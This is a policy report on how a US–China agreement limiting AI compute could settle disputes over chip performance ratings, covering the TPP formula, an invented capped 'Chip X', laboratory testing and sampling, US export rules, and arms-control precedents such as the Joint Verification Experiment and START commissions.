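# Settling disputes over AI chip ratings: joint commissions, technical secretariats, neutral experts and arbitration panels

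## How an AI chip is rated and where two states can disagree

An agreement to limit AI computing power would restrict or monitor the specialized chips that train and run AI systems, much as arms control treaties restrict missiles and warheads. To count chips of different makes against one limit, the parties would have to give each chip type a rating, a number for how much computing capacity it contributes. The United States and China could disagree about a new chip's rating. No such agreement is in force, but researchers have published draft texts, and US export law already uses a similar rating to help decide which chips need a license.

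Published work covers how to find and monitor chips in detail, but has little on what happens when two governments rate the same chip differently. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) sorts the enforcement measures in eight proposals for international AI agreements. It divides an agreement into rules, institutions and technical mechanisms, places dispute settlement with the institutions, and analyzes only the mechanisms. Evidence on rating disputes therefore has to come from the draft agreements, chip export rules and older treaties on other subjects. Any lesson for chips drawn from another field is an inference.

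### Why an agreement needs a number for each chip

One detailed draft comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a US nonprofit that wants governments to halt the development of AI far beyond human ability. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a coalition led by the United States and China that would ban any training run of more than 10^24 floating-point operations (single additions or multiplications) and monitor any run above 10^22.

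Inspectors cannot watch every computer, so the draft also sets a size limit. Any cluster with more capacity than 16 of Nvidia's H100 data-center chips must sit in a declared facility that the parties can monitor, while smaller clusters may stay outside such facilities. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so few private individuals would exceed the limit by accident. Leaving small clusters unmonitored is tolerable because they are slow. Sixteen H100s would need about a week to perform 10^22 operations and, by the same arithmetic, about two years to perform 10^24.

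Real data centers contain chips other than H100s. The clusters that Scher and colleagues list as over the limit include an Nvidia server with newer chips, a group of 32 Google chips, and CloudMatrix 384, a Chinese system. To tell whether a room is over the limit, someone has to convert every chip in it to a common unit and add up the results. Koopmanschap and Barten note that drafters can write a threshold in total operations, operations per second or other measures, and that the agreement must also specify which chip types to track. Whatever the measure, a wrong rating for one chip type makes the total wrong for every cluster that contains it.

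### The formula and the unit

Both the US export rules and the draft use a measure called Total Processing Performance (TPP):

TPP = 2 × (trillions of non-sparse multiply-accumulate operations per second) × (bit length of the inputs)

A multiply-accumulate operation multiplies two numbers and adds the product to a running total. AI training consists largely of these steps. Each one counts as two operations, which is why there is a 2 in the formula. "Non-sparse" means the count leaves out the extra speed some chips gain by skipping multiplications by zero. The bit length is the number of binary digits in each input. Chips run faster on shorter numbers, and multiplying by the bit length roughly offsets this. For example, a chip that runs exactly twice as fast on 8-bit inputs as on 16-bit inputs has the same TPP at both lengths.

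Scher and colleagues put the H100's speed at 989 trillion floating-point operations per second (TFLOP/s) in 16-bit arithmetic, which is 494.5 trillion multiply-accumulates per second. Its TPP is therefore 2 × 494.5 × 16 = 15,824. Multiplying TFLOP/s by bit length gives the same answer. One H100-equivalent is 15,824 TPP, so the limit of 16 H100-equivalents is 253,184 TPP.

Even this yardstick depends on which figure the drafters choose. In an earlier draft treaty on the website If Anyone Builds It, a companion to a 2025 book on the dangers of superintelligence, the H100 counts as 990 TFLOP/s, or 15,840 TPP, and the limit is 253,440. The gap is a tenth of one percent and will almost never matter, but sixteen chips of exactly 15,840 TPP each would be right at the earlier limit, free of monitoring, and would exceed the later one by 256 TPP. Neither figure is an error, so a treaty would have to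 state the number, because a reference to "one H100" doesn't settle which figure applies.

US export rules already use TPP. A rule that took effect on November 19, 2026 requires an export license for advanced chips going to any data center that provides more than 12,000,000 aggregate TPP to companies headquartered in China or certain other countries, as Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains. That is the capacity of about 758 H100s. Applicants for licenses to export AI chips must state the total TPP of each item themselves, according to the text of the regulations at CustomsMobile. In US practice, then, ratings begin as declarations by someone with an interest in the result. Ratings under a treaty would probably begin the same way, with a declaring party (the state that declares a rating for a chip made or used under its jurisdiction)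 and sometimes a challenging party (the state that considers the rating wrong).

### Facts, rules and metrics

Two governments can disagree about a rating for three quite different reasons, and the remedy depends on which reason is at work.

Two states may disagree about a fact, such as how many multiply-accumulates per second a chip performs. Two laboratories could get different results because they cooled the chip differently, ran different software or received samples from different production batches. The state challenging the rating might suspect that the sample was slower than the chips in the data center. These questions are hard in practice, but they have answers, and a measurement both states trust would settle the dispute.

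Two states may agree on every measurement but disagree about what the rating rule means. The United States has already had this problem with its own exporters. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department office that runs export controls, first rated AI chips in October 2022 by multiplying bit length by trillions of operations per second. BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), the notice that replaced this measure with TPP, reports a complaint that the rule did not define "operations" and that the industry had no consistent definition either. Another commenter asked whether the rule's wording about bit manipulation might cover any data processing, including by a chip in a network router. BIS agreed that the calculation was ambiguous. After consulting its technical advisory committee, it considered writing a practitioner's guide, then decided to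 change the rule's text.

That episode ended easily because the same agency wrote the rule, heard the complaints and could rewrite it. Two states have no such agency above them, and by the time an ambiguity came to light, each would know which reading favored its own chips.

The MIRI draft has similar gaps. Its formula uses the bit length of the inputs, but most AI chips work in several formats, and the definition does not specify which one to use. Suppose a chip reaches 400 TFLOP/s on 16-bit inputs and 1,200 on 8-bit inputs. Its TPP is 6,400 by one reading and 9,600 by the other, and laboratory tests cannot settle which reading applies. Scher and colleagues closed this gap for training runs by counting the 16-bit equivalent or the total in the format used, whichever is higher. They could presumably extend the same solution to chips, and they note that much of the detail would have to go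 into annexes.

Finally, both states may accept the measurements and the reading of the rule, but one may object that the metric does not suit the chip. US export controls again provide a precedent. Until 2006 they rated computers by "composite theoretical performance", in millions of theoretical operations per second. An interagency group from the Departments of Defense, State, Energy and Commerce concluded that this measure had fallen behind advances in computer design. It rated cheap systems built from ordinary microprocessors about the same as specialized vector computers, which mattered far more for national security. The Federal Register notice announcing the replacement, *Implementation of New Formula for Calculating Computer Performance* (2006), contains no suggestion that anyone had measured wrongly.

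The same could happen to TPP. It leaves out memory, although a chip's memory capacity and the speed of access to it affect how well the chip trains large models. Scher and colleagues defend this choice by arguing that operations per second matter most. But their draft also limits a cluster's total memory to 1,280 gigabytes, which the earlier draft did not, to prevent illicit training spread over many small clusters. So they too seem to have concluded that speed alone is an incomplete measure. Programmable chips are harder to rate. One commenter told BIS that such a chip has no inherent capacity for calculation, since its performance depends on how the user configures it. BIS replied that its simpler formula dealt with the point. That may be true for the paperwork, but the chip's theoretical speed still depends partly on assumptions.

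To fix a bad metric, the parties would have to amend the rule or give someone else the power to amend it. Better testing or a careful reading of the treaty would not fix it. A procedure that works well for disputes about measurements may therefore be unsuited to disputes about metrics, and a challenging party would have to state early on what kind of dispute it is raising.

### Chip X

From here on, this report uses an invented example, Chip X. It is a new AI chip that its maker sells with a speed cap in the firmware, the built-in software that controls the hardware. The declaring party rates it at the capped speed, 500 TFLOP/s in 16-bit arithmetic. The challenging party replies that users can remove the cap, and that the chip then reaches 800 TFLOP/s.

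| | Declared rating | Challenger's rating |
|---|---|---|
| Speed in 16-bit arithmetic | 500 TFLOP/s | 800 TFLOP/s |
| TPP | 8,000 | 12,800 |
| H100-equivalents | 0.506 | 0.809 |
| Chips allowed at an unmonitored site | 31 | 19 |

The last row divides the limit of 253,184 TPP by each rating and rounds down. It ignores the draft's memory limit, which could change the result. If each Chip X had more than about 67 gigabytes of memory, a site would reach the memory limit before its nineteenth chip, and the dispute over speed would make no difference. If each had less than about 41 gigabytes, the full difference between 19 and 31 chips would apply.

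A wrong rating in either direction does harm. If the challenger is right but the declared rating stands, a site with 31 chips could hold about 25 H100-equivalents without monitoring, more than one and a half times the limit. Running at full speed, it could complete 10^22 operations in under five days instead of a week, and the forbidden 10^24 in about 15 months instead of two years. If the cap is sound but the challenger's rating prevails, sites with 19 chips would have less than ten H100-equivalents of real capacity, and the owners of anything larger would have to declare their facilities and admit inspectors for no good reason. Over hundreds of sites, the first mistake would become a serious security problem and the second a serious expense.

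The dispute is partly about facts, such as whether a user can remove the cap, with what tools and at what cost, and whether the chip then sustains 800 TFLOP/s or overheats within a minute. But the parties could agree on all of that and still disagree about the rating, because the formula does not settle whether a rating applies to the chip as sold or to the fastest state anyone could put it in. The commentary by Scher and colleagues somewhat supports the challenger, since it would bring chips above the threshold under monitoring if they "could be configured for training or running AIs". However, that passage concerns which chips the agreement covers, not the speed at which a covered chip counts, and a commentary may carry less weight than the treaty's text. The declaring party could add that Chip X's memory is too slow to keep up with 800 TFLOP/s, which would make the higher figure only theoretical,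 but that is an objection to TPP itself.

There are four main ways to settle such a case. A joint commission consists of representatives of the two governments and could change Chip X's rating only if both agreed. The MIRI draft relies on much the same principle for its main decisions. A technical secretariat, the permanent professional staff of a treaty organization, could examine the chip and report its findings or, if the treaty allowed it, set the rating. In expert determination, the parties agree in advance to accept an appointed specialist's decision on a technical question. An arbitration panel, modeled on those at the World Trade Organization, is a small tribunal appointed for one dispute. It would rule on both the facts and the meaning of the treaty.

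### Where US–China talks stand

Washington and Beijing are not yet discussing any of this. President Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington in September 2026 produced a channel for communicating about incidents and a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of "super intelligence", the term the two leaders agreed to use for AI. The next exchange in the dialogue was due by November. *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026) pointed out that the White House fact sheet did not define an incident. The summit brought no major breakthroughs, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026), though some analysts valued the working groups it created.

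President Donald Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on November 19, the day the new US rule on remote access to chips took effect. According to the Chinese account, Xi called for coordination against AI security risks and for keeping AI under human control, while Trump called for cooperation on super intelligence (Xiong, 2026, *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations*). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said afterwards that the leaders had agreed to keep humans involved in major military decisions that use AI. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) noted that neither government had explained how this would work. The disputes over AI chips and export controls remained unresolved, according to *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026). Neither summit produced a limit on computing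 power or an agreed way to measure it.

The US government has also limited what the talks may lead to. Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House science office, wrote after the September summit that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance", and Trump spoke in Shenzhen against global AI regulation, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). The administration would presumably accept a two-country commission more readily than an international secretariat or a tribunal.

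The chip trade is shifting in a way that would make ratings harder to check. The H200 is still the most advanced Nvidia chip that China can buy under license, and Bessent described a "paucity of orders" for it as China builds up its own chip industry, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). If Chinese data centers come to use mostly Chinese-designed chips, US officials will have less first-hand knowledge of those chips and will rely more on what Beijing declares.

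## Testing the disputed chip

Researchers already give different speeds for Huawei's Ascend chips, the leading Chinese AI accelerators. Four engineering papers from the second half of 2026 each state a theoretical peak speed for 16-bit arithmetic. For the 910B3 model, *AscendFHE* (2026) gives 295 TFLOP/s and *AscSpMM* (2026) gives 313. The 910B comes in several versions, so the figures in *Ascend-SpMM* (2026) and *Adaptive Matrix Multiplication for Dynamic Shapes on Ascend NPUs* (2026) may describe different hardware.

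| Source | Hardware | Peak, 16-bit (TFLOP/s) | TPP | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Ascend-SpMM* | Atlas 800I A2 | 280 | 4,480 | 0.28 |
| *AscendFHE* | 910B3 | 295 | 4,720 | 0.30 |
| *AscSpMM* | 910B3 | 313 | 5,008 | 0.32 |
| *Adaptive Matrix Multiplication for Dynamic Shapes on Ascend NPUs* | 910B with 24 cores | 376 | 6,016 | 0.38 |

The two figures for the 910B3 are only six percent apart, and a slightly different assumption about clock speed would be enough to explain the gap. But they fall on either side of 4,800 TPP, the threshold at which the 2023 text of the US export rules put a chip in the upper control category whatever its size. These researchers had no treaty limit at stake, as two governments would.

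### Peak speed and measured speed

A laboratory can't measure TPP directly, because it is a theoretical peak. In its 2023 technical notes, BIS told exporters to calculate the rate "at its maximum value theoretically possible" and to assume that this is the highest figure the manufacturer claims in its literature. Netlib's *Theoretical Peak Performance*, a reference page on computer performance, describes the peak as an upper limit on speed guaranteed by the vendor. Real programs run slower, because the arithmetic units spend part of their time waiting for data.

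A measurement therefore sets a lower bound on the chip's performance. If a laboratory gets 616 TFLOP/s out of Chip X, the declared 500 understates what the hardware can do. If it gets 450, the chip might still be capable of 800 with better software or different settings. So a test can prove the challenging party's claim that the rating is too low, but it can't prove that the declaring party's rating is correct.

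The other way to find the peak is to multiply the number of arithmetic units by the operations each performs per clock cycle and by the clock speed. Outsiders can do some of this without the maker's help. *Investigating the GPU Neural Accelerators on Apple A19/M5* reports a measured rate of about 7.5 TFLOP/s in 16-bit matrix arithmetic on a phone chip with five graphics cores, and infers 1,024 operations per core per cycle. At that rate, a 40-core chip with an assumed clock speed of 1.75 GHz would reach roughly 70 TFLOP/s. *Getting peak TOPS on a Ryzen AI 7 350 NPU* describes a similar attempt to trace an advertised 50 trillion operations per second back to the hardware.

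Suppose the firmware of Chip X limits the clock to 1.0 GHz, but the silicon can run at 1.6 GHz. The capped chip performs 500,000 operations per cycle, so it would reach 800 TFLOP/s at the higher clock. In this case, a laboratory could work out most of the answer without removing the cap. If the firmware instead switches off some of the arithmetic units, tests of the capped chip provide no information about those units, so someone has to unlock the chip or study its design.

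A treaty could rate chips by what they deliver in use instead of by their theoretical peaks, which would change who gains. *From Nominal Capacity to Deliverable Compute* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) proposes such a unit for a network of data centers in Shanghai, and compares ratings calibrated on real use with ratings projected from data sheets. The two methods differed by 10.5 percent for Nvidia's H200 and 74.2 percent for AMD's MI300X. For two Chinese chips, the Ascend 910B and Muxi's C500, they differed by about 31 percent in the opposite direction. I would not put much weight on the exact percentages. The unit covers more than raw speed, and its authors, who work for the company promoting it, concede that nobody can reproduce the calibrated values from vendors' data sheets. But if the pattern held, each government would know before any test which method favored its own industry, so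 the parties would do well to agree on a method before any chip is in dispute.

### Samples and custody

The procedure described here applies performance studies, US export rules and ordinary laboratory practice to Chip X.

The testers need to know exactly which product they are testing. Even "H100" is ambiguous, since *AscendFHE* lists the plug-in card version at 756 TFLOP/s, about three quarters of the 989 TFLOP/s that defines the H100-equivalent. The testers also need typical units, because tiny manufacturing differences change the clock speed each chip can reach (*ClusterBench*, 2026). Sinha, Guliani and colleagues measured more than 90 percent of the graphics chips in five large computing clusters in *Not All GPUs Are Created Equal* (2022). Within a cluster, chips of the same model varied by 7 to 9 percent in matrix multiplication, and the worst outliers took one and a half times as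 long as the median chip.

According to *AI Benchmark Democratization and Carpentry* (2025), a given chip's relative performance stays consistent over time, and variation between chips grows as transistors shrink. A declaring party could therefore test its stock privately and hand over slow units, while a challenger with access to the chips could pick the fastest. To prevent this, the parties could draw serial numbers at random from production records or, better, from racks already in use.

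A handful of chips is enough to rate a design, but checking that a data center's chips match the design takes more. If the owner has unlocked one chip in ten, inspectors need a random sample of 29 to have a 95 percent chance of finding at least one unlocked chip. They need 299 if only one in a hundred is unlocked.

Someone could swap a chip or load different firmware onto it between selection and testing. To guard against this, both parties would seal the packages, record the serial numbers and travel with the shipment. They would also keep a few sealed spares so that, if a result looked suspicious, they could run a second test rather than argue about what happened in transit.

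### Firmware, clocks and cooling

This step is the easiest to manipulate and the most important for Chip X. AMD publishes export ratings for its server processors but warns that firmware upgrades, among other changes, can make the information inaccurate (AMD, 2026). A rating therefore has to name a firmware version, and the testers have to confirm that the chips in the data center run it.

Firmware could also detect a test and slow the chip down. Similarly, Volkswagen's diesel cars ran software that detected official emissions tests and cut pollution only during them. Testers can make a test harder to detect by writing some of the test programs themselves and keeping them secret until the day of the test.

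A chip's settings alone are poor evidence of how fast it is running. Sinha and colleagues confirmed that the chips on one cluster had a maximum clock of 1,530 MHz, but power management kept them at 1,300 to 1,440 MHz. Their speed followed the actual clock almost perfectly. A laboratory therefore has to log clock, power and temperature throughout the test. *Methodology for GPU Frequency Switching Latency Measurement* (2025) describes testing only the front row of chips in a server to keep heat from affecting the results. The parties to a treaty test would fix the power limit and cooling in advance, because a hot room would help the declaring party and an exotic cooling system would help the challenger.

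The laboratory would test Chip X twice, once with the cap in place and once after trying to remove it. The parties would have to agree beforehand on the tools, time and budget for that attempt. If the chip accepts only firmware signed with the maker's secret key, an outside laboratory may never get past the cap, while the maker could remove it in minutes. A failed attempt would show that ordinary buyers can't unlock the chip. But the treaty is supposed to constrain the declaring government, which could still have the cap removed if the maker is under its jurisdiction.

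### Number format and software

The US rules are clearer than the MIRI draft on number format. If a chip's TPP differs by bit length, exporters use the highest value. A laboratory following that rule would have to test every format, because the relative speed of formats depends on the chip's design and can't be worked out from a single test. *Emulation of Complex Matrix Multiplication based on the Chinese Remainder Theorem* (2025) reports that Nvidia's B200 processes 8-bit integers about 61 times as fast as the faster of two floating-point modes, while the ratio on the MI300X is 16.

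The tests must also leave out sparsity, the speed gained by skipping zeros. Chip makers publish figures with and without it, as Qualcomm's *Dense TOPS vs. sparse TOPS* (2025) explains, and even specialists can mix them up. TechInsights' *Trump Approves H200 Exports to China* (2025) put the H200 at 3,958 TFLOP/s and the H20, a weaker chip that Nvidia made for China, at 296, and called this a thirteenfold difference. But the H200 has the same arithmetic speed as the H100, whose TPP works out to 1,978 TFLOP/s at 8 bits, almost exactly half of 3,958, so the comparison apparently used a sparse figure for the H200 and a dense one for the H20. With dense figures for both, the ratio is a little under seven, close to the factor of six in Tang and Tran's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026).

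Poorly tuned software can hide as much of a chip's performance as firmware can. *SGEMM-cube* (2025) describes carefully tuned code that got about 60 TFLOP/s from Huawei's older Ascend 910A in a 32-bit calculation, close to the 63 or so that Huawei's own library got from the newer 910B3. At its best, the tuned code reached 77 percent of the older chip's theoretical ceiling for that method. If Chip X ran without its cap and reached 77 percent of a peak of 800 TFLOP/s, the laboratory would measure about 616 TFLOP/s. That would be enough to refute a hardware peak of 500 but not to establish 800.

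A declaring party could supply a mediocre compiler, the program that translates code into instructions for the chip, and truthfully report slow results. The remedy is to let both sides bring their own code and to count the fastest run that produces correct answers. Checking the answers matters because a program that skips work or rounds too coarsely can make the chip look faster than it is.

### Runs, uncertainty and the report

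Sinha and colleagues ran one warm-up and then 100 repetitions of the same multiplication on each chip. They made the matrices large enough for the power management to settle, repeated the work over days or weeks, and used medians to keep one-off glitches from skewing the results. A rating test could copy most of this, but the median suits a study of typical performance, while a peak rating requires the highest speed a chip can sustain. The parties would have to agree how many minutes a chip must hold that speed before they saw any data, to avoid arguing about it afterwards.

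The laboratory would separately report two kinds of uncertainty, the variation between repeated runs on one chip and the variation between chips. A spread of 8 percent could explain the whole disagreement over the 910B3, but not the one over Chip X, where the challenger's figure is 60 percent above the declared figure.

A useful test report would list the serial numbers, firmware, code, power, temperatures and every run, including failed ones. It would give the chip's rating under each plausible reading of the rule and leave the choice of reading to whichever body the treaty empowers to act on the result.

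For Chip X, such a test could settle the factual questions about the cap, but not the objection about slow memory or whether the treaty rates chips as sold or at their fastest. The US text doesn't help much with that choice. Its standard of the maximum "theoretically possible" favors the challenger, but it also assumes that this maximum equals the maker's highest claim, which favors the declaring party if the maker advertises only 500.

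### The US testing rule of January 2026

The United States already requires outside laboratories to check the performance of some AI chips. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), which took effect on January 15, replaced a presumption of denial with case-by-case review for certain chips exported from the United States to China and Macau. To qualify, a chip must have a TPP below 21,000, or about 1.33 H100-equivalents, and total memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second. Nvidia's H200 and AMD's MI325X meet both conditions.

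The laboratory must confirm that four figures are at or below those in the license application: TPP, memory bandwidth, the speed of the chip's connections to other hardware, and the amount of memory packaged with the chip. The laboratory must have its headquarters in the United States, do the testing there, and not be controlled by companies from China or other listed countries. It may not own a stake in any party to the sale, and it may not profit from the export beyond its testing fee.

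A laboratory must review every shipment, but it may do so by testing a representative sample that it picks from the batch. The rule's text therefore supports a legal commentary on JD Supra, which describes tests of representative samples, over Tom's Hardware's *The Nvidia H200 export saga, as it happened*, which reported that each chip must pass through US territory for inspection. The rule sets no sample size, test method or margin of error. A Bureau of Industry and Security press release also mentioned verifying "security", but the figures the laboratory must confirm all concern performance.

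The rule has a technical weakness as a model for a treaty, because it requires the laboratory to certify that a chip is *no faster* than declared, and a speed test can't prove that. Published specifications and years of outside experience fill the gap for a well-known chip like the H200, but little would fill it for a new chip from a secretive maker. The rule also has hardly any track record. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads BIS, told Congress in July that exports of H200s to China had been "minimal", according to AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026). *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) reported that a limited number had reached China by August.

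Beijing would have good reason to reject such a laboratory as a neutral tester, even if its staff are honest. BIS can disqualify it at any time and for any reason. The exporter chooses it and passes its certificate to BIS, and the Chinese buyer has no right to attend the test or contest the result. Tang and Tran, like IAPS's *New BIS Licensing Policy for H200s*, point out that the testing requirement also forces the chips onto US soil, where the government can collect a 25 percent tariff. BIS also has a stake in the outcome. Three people cited in The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* said Kessler pressed his staff to approve H200 sales faster.

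All of this is acceptable in a domestic licensing system, where the laboratory works for the regulator. But a treaty laboratory would have to answer to both states or to neither. Otherwise the challenger would be asking its rival to accept a measurement that the rival could not check.

### Chinese institutes and the MLPerf benchmark

Washington could object to China's testing bodies on much the same grounds. Two of the best known for testing AI hardware are the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, which has run a benchmark for AI chips with an industry alliance, and the China Electronics Standardization Institute, which leads a benchmark called AISBench. Both answer to the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology, which also promotes the domestic chip industry.

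An American and a Chinese laboratory could also issue different ratings for the same chip, even if both worked honestly, because each might follow its own country's convention. Li and colleagues cite two Chinese standards from 2026 for counting computing capacity, and describe the statistical practice as adding up theoretical peaks in 32-bit arithmetic. US rules take the highest TPP at any bit length.

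Rival chip makers can check each other's numbers through MLPerf, a set of benchmarks run by MLCommons, a consortium whose members include chip makers and their customers. Companies test their own systems, for example by timing how long they take to train a particular model to a set accuracy, and submit the results with their code. Before publication, the other submitters can examine the entries and file objections. A review committee then decides whether an entry complies with the rules, and the submitter may have to correct it, move it to a less restrictive category or withdraw it. In the benchmarks for running trained models, the organizers also select some entries for an auditor to try to reproduce. Separate compliance tests check for tricks such as storing and reusing answers.

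MLPerf's review works because the reviewers are competitors, who have strong reasons to look for cheating and the expertise to find it. A treaty could borrow the exchange of code and the period for objections, but the committee would be harder to copy. In MLPerf, many companies judge one, and a company that dislikes a ruling loses only a published score. With two states, there is no disinterested majority. MLPerf results also depend heavily on software and are a poor measure of theoretical peak performance, so they could show that a rating is too low but could not be used to set one.

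### The Joint Verification Experiment

The United States and the Soviet Union had a dispute with a similar structure over the Threshold Test Ban Treaty of 1974, which limited underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons. Neither had ratified the treaty by 1988, but both governments said they would respect the limit. The Reagan administration said the Soviet Union had probably exceeded it.

The disagreement was largely about calibration. American analysts estimated the size of Soviet explosions from seismic waves recorded far away, and the strength of those waves depends on the rock they pass through. The rock at the Soviet site in Kazakhstan transmitted the waves better than the rock at the Nevada site, so a formula based on Nevada made Soviet explosions look too large. The United States wanted to measure on site with a method called CORRTEX. Technicians lower a cable into a hole near the explosive,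 the shock wave crushes the cable from the bottom up, and the rate at which it shortens gives the yield. The Soviet Union preferred seismic monitoring.

In 1988, American and Soviet teams measured two nuclear explosions, one in Nevada on August 17 and one at Semipalatinsk, in Kazakhstan, on September 14. Each was planned to be between 100 and 150 kilotons. Both teams took readings beside the explosions, and both countries also recorded them on seismometers. Each side could then compare its method with the other's on the same explosion, and the United States had a direct measurement from Semipalatinsk, the site it had been arguing about.

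In June 1990 the two governments signed a new verification protocol that allowed on-site measurement of tests planned to exceed 50 kilotons, and the treaty entered into force that December. Quickly improving relations also helped, but the experiment had replaced an argument about formulas with procedures that both sides' technicians had used together.

If the same design were used for chips, each country would host a test, and both teams would measure an H100 and Chip X on their own equipment. If the teams disagreed about the H100, the problem would be in their methods, and they could fix it before turning to the politically important chip. The analogy is imperfect because an explosion has one true yield, whereas the peak speed of Chip X depends partly on what the treaty means by "peak". But a chip survives its test, so a skeptical government can ask to run it again.

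### Protecting chip secrets

Chip makers would resist a thorough test because it could expose the design of the arithmetic units, the compiler, the firmware and its signing keys. These are all commercially valuable, and some could help an attacker. Variation between samples might also reveal how well a factory is working, which Chinese manufacturers under US sanctions would particularly want to hide.

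Nuclear testers had to protect more sensitive secrets than chip testers would. A cable beside a warhead can pick up signals that reveal its design, so the two sides used equipment that blocked those signals and let through only what they needed to estimate the yield. Chip testers could do something similar. The host would keep the chip in a room without network connections, the visiting team would submit programs and watch them run, and only agreed measurements would leave the room. Afterwards the host would keep or destroy any storage device that had been connected to the chip.

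That protects secrets well if the test consists of running programs, but less well if the parties need to establish the theoretical peak, because someone then has to count arithmetic units, including any that the firmware has switched off. One compromise is to let two or three cleared specialists examine the design at the maker's premises and report a single number. The other government then has to trust those specialists, who may well have worked for one of the companies involved.

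US export law would also limit testing. Under the January rule, an application to send China a chip with a TPP of 21,000 or more still faces a presumption of denial, with no exception for test samples. Unless the treaty or a change in US rules created an exception, Chinese officials would have little prospect of testing the newest American chips in China, while American officials could ask to test the newest Chinese ones.

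## Settlement by consensus in a joint commission

A laboratory can report how fast Chip X runs with and without its cap, but in a joint commission both governments must agree on which figure becomes the rating. The challenging party therefore has to persuade the declaring party or offer it something in return.

### How the procedure works

The United States used this method for decades with the Soviet Union and then with Russia. *Monitoring, Verification, & Compliance Resolution in US-Russian Arms Control* (Podvig and Woolf, 2019) names four such bodies. The Standing Consultative Commission served the 1972 agreements from the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT), and the Special Verification Commission served the 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty. The Joint Compliance and Inspection Commission served the 1991 Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (START), and the Bilateral Consultative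 Commission served the 2010 New START treaty. None of these agreements created an independent organization to investigate or rule on disputes. Each government monitored the other with its own satellites and, under the later treaties, its own inspectors, and judged for itself whether the other was complying.

A case starts when one government raises a question, for example because its inspectors have found a missile that doesn't match the declared measurements. The other government explains. If that isn't enough, the two exchange photographs or measurements in confidence, and experts from both delegations go through them together. The SALT commission's regulations kept its proceedings private unless both commissioners agreed to publish. At the end, the delegations issue a joint statement or read out matching ones. If they can't agree, nothing changes, and a dissatisfied government can take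 the matter to its political leaders or, in an extreme case, leave the treaty.

Most of this work was routine, but some of it resembled rating a chip, because the parties had to agree what a declared number meant. When Russia was destroying its SS-25 missiles, it declared that a burned-out first stage was 6.5 meters long. The START commission defined that length as the distance between the extreme points of the cylindrical part of the motor case, excluding anything that protrudes, according to a 2005 US diplomatic cable reproduced by the New Zealand news site Scoop. Under the same text, inspectors could use Russia's photographs and measurements only to confirm the missile type. A chip commission could likewise specify the firmware and number format used for a rating, and restrict how the other government uses the supporting data.

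The parties could also settle a practical problem without resolving the legal question behind it. In a statement on measuring SS-25 missile canisters, the United States committed to measuring a canister on a road-mobile launcher once a year, "without prejudice to the U.S. legal position" on the inspection rules. Two governments could accept a number for Chip X on the same terms, each keeping its own view of what the formula requires, but they would then have the same argument about the next capped chip.

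The United States had to answer questions in the START commission as well as ask them. In November 2005 it reaffirmed to the commission that its Trident II missiles carried no more than eight warheads each, according to Scoop's *Coordinated Plenary Statement on Reentry Vehicle Inspections of Trident II SLBMs*. Semenov (2021), in *Strategic Offensive Arms Control in Russia-U.S. Relations*, recounts questions in the commission about the deployment of American bombers, and American complaints that inspectors sometimes couldn't verify the number of warheads on a Russian missile. A government has some reason to be reasonable when it questions others if it expects to be questioned later.

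START itself contained a kind of rating. Semenov explains that each ballistic missile counted as carrying the largest number of warheads its owner had tested it with, however many it actually carried. An American bomber equipped for long-range cruise missiles counted as ten warheads and a Soviet one as eight, up to set quotas. These figures were negotiated conventions that spared inspectors from looking inside every missile and bomber. Applied to chips, the missile rule would favor the challenging party, because once the maker had tested Chip X at 800 TFLOP/s, every Chip X would count at 800, even if it was capped at a lower speed.

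### Krasnoyarsk, the RS-24 and the 9M729

Podvig and Woolf examine three more serious disputes, in which Moscow had built something that the treaty appeared to forbid. The cases show what a commission can contribute, but not how often commissions succeed, because Podvig and Woolf chose them as illustrations and left out the complaints that Moscow raised.

The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, one of the 1972 SALT agreements, required the parties to build large early-warning radars on the "periphery" of their territory, facing outward. A radar in the interior might have guided interceptors for a nationwide missile defense, which the treaty banned. In the early 1980s the United States detected a radar under construction near Krasnoyarsk, in Siberia, and raised the matter in the SALT commission in 1983. The Soviet Union replied that the radar would track objects in space, which the treaty allowed,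 and suggested a definition of "periphery" that would have included Krasnoyarsk. As with Chip X, the parties disagreed about both a fact and the meaning of a rule.

In the commission, Soviet representatives had to concede that the radar was poorly suited to tracking objects in space. Three members of the US Congress who visited the site in 1987 also publicly questioned the claim that this was its purpose. But Moscow kept denying a violation until September 1989, when Mikhail Gorbachev agreed in a letter to President George H. W. Bush to dismantle the radar. Gorbachev wanted further nuclear disarmament, and American officials had reportedly warned that the Senate was unlikely to approve START while the issue remained open. The commission had given both governments a common understanding of the dispute, but the prospect of a larger deal produced the concession. The six-year wait did little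 military harm, because the radar could not have contributed much to defending Soviet territory.

The commission did more in the case of the RS-24, and the politics were easier. START prohibited the parties from adding warheads to existing types of missile and required any new type to be substantially different from the old ones. Russia's only long-range land-based missile in production, the Topol-M, carried a single warhead, while its older missiles with several warheads were wearing out. In 2007 Russia tested a Topol-M with multiple warheads and declared it a new type, the RS-24. Podvig and Woolf write that this would normally count as a violation, and arguably a militarily significant one, since it let Russia deploy hundreds of warheads it otherwise could not have deployed. The United States apparently decided not to pursue the matter.

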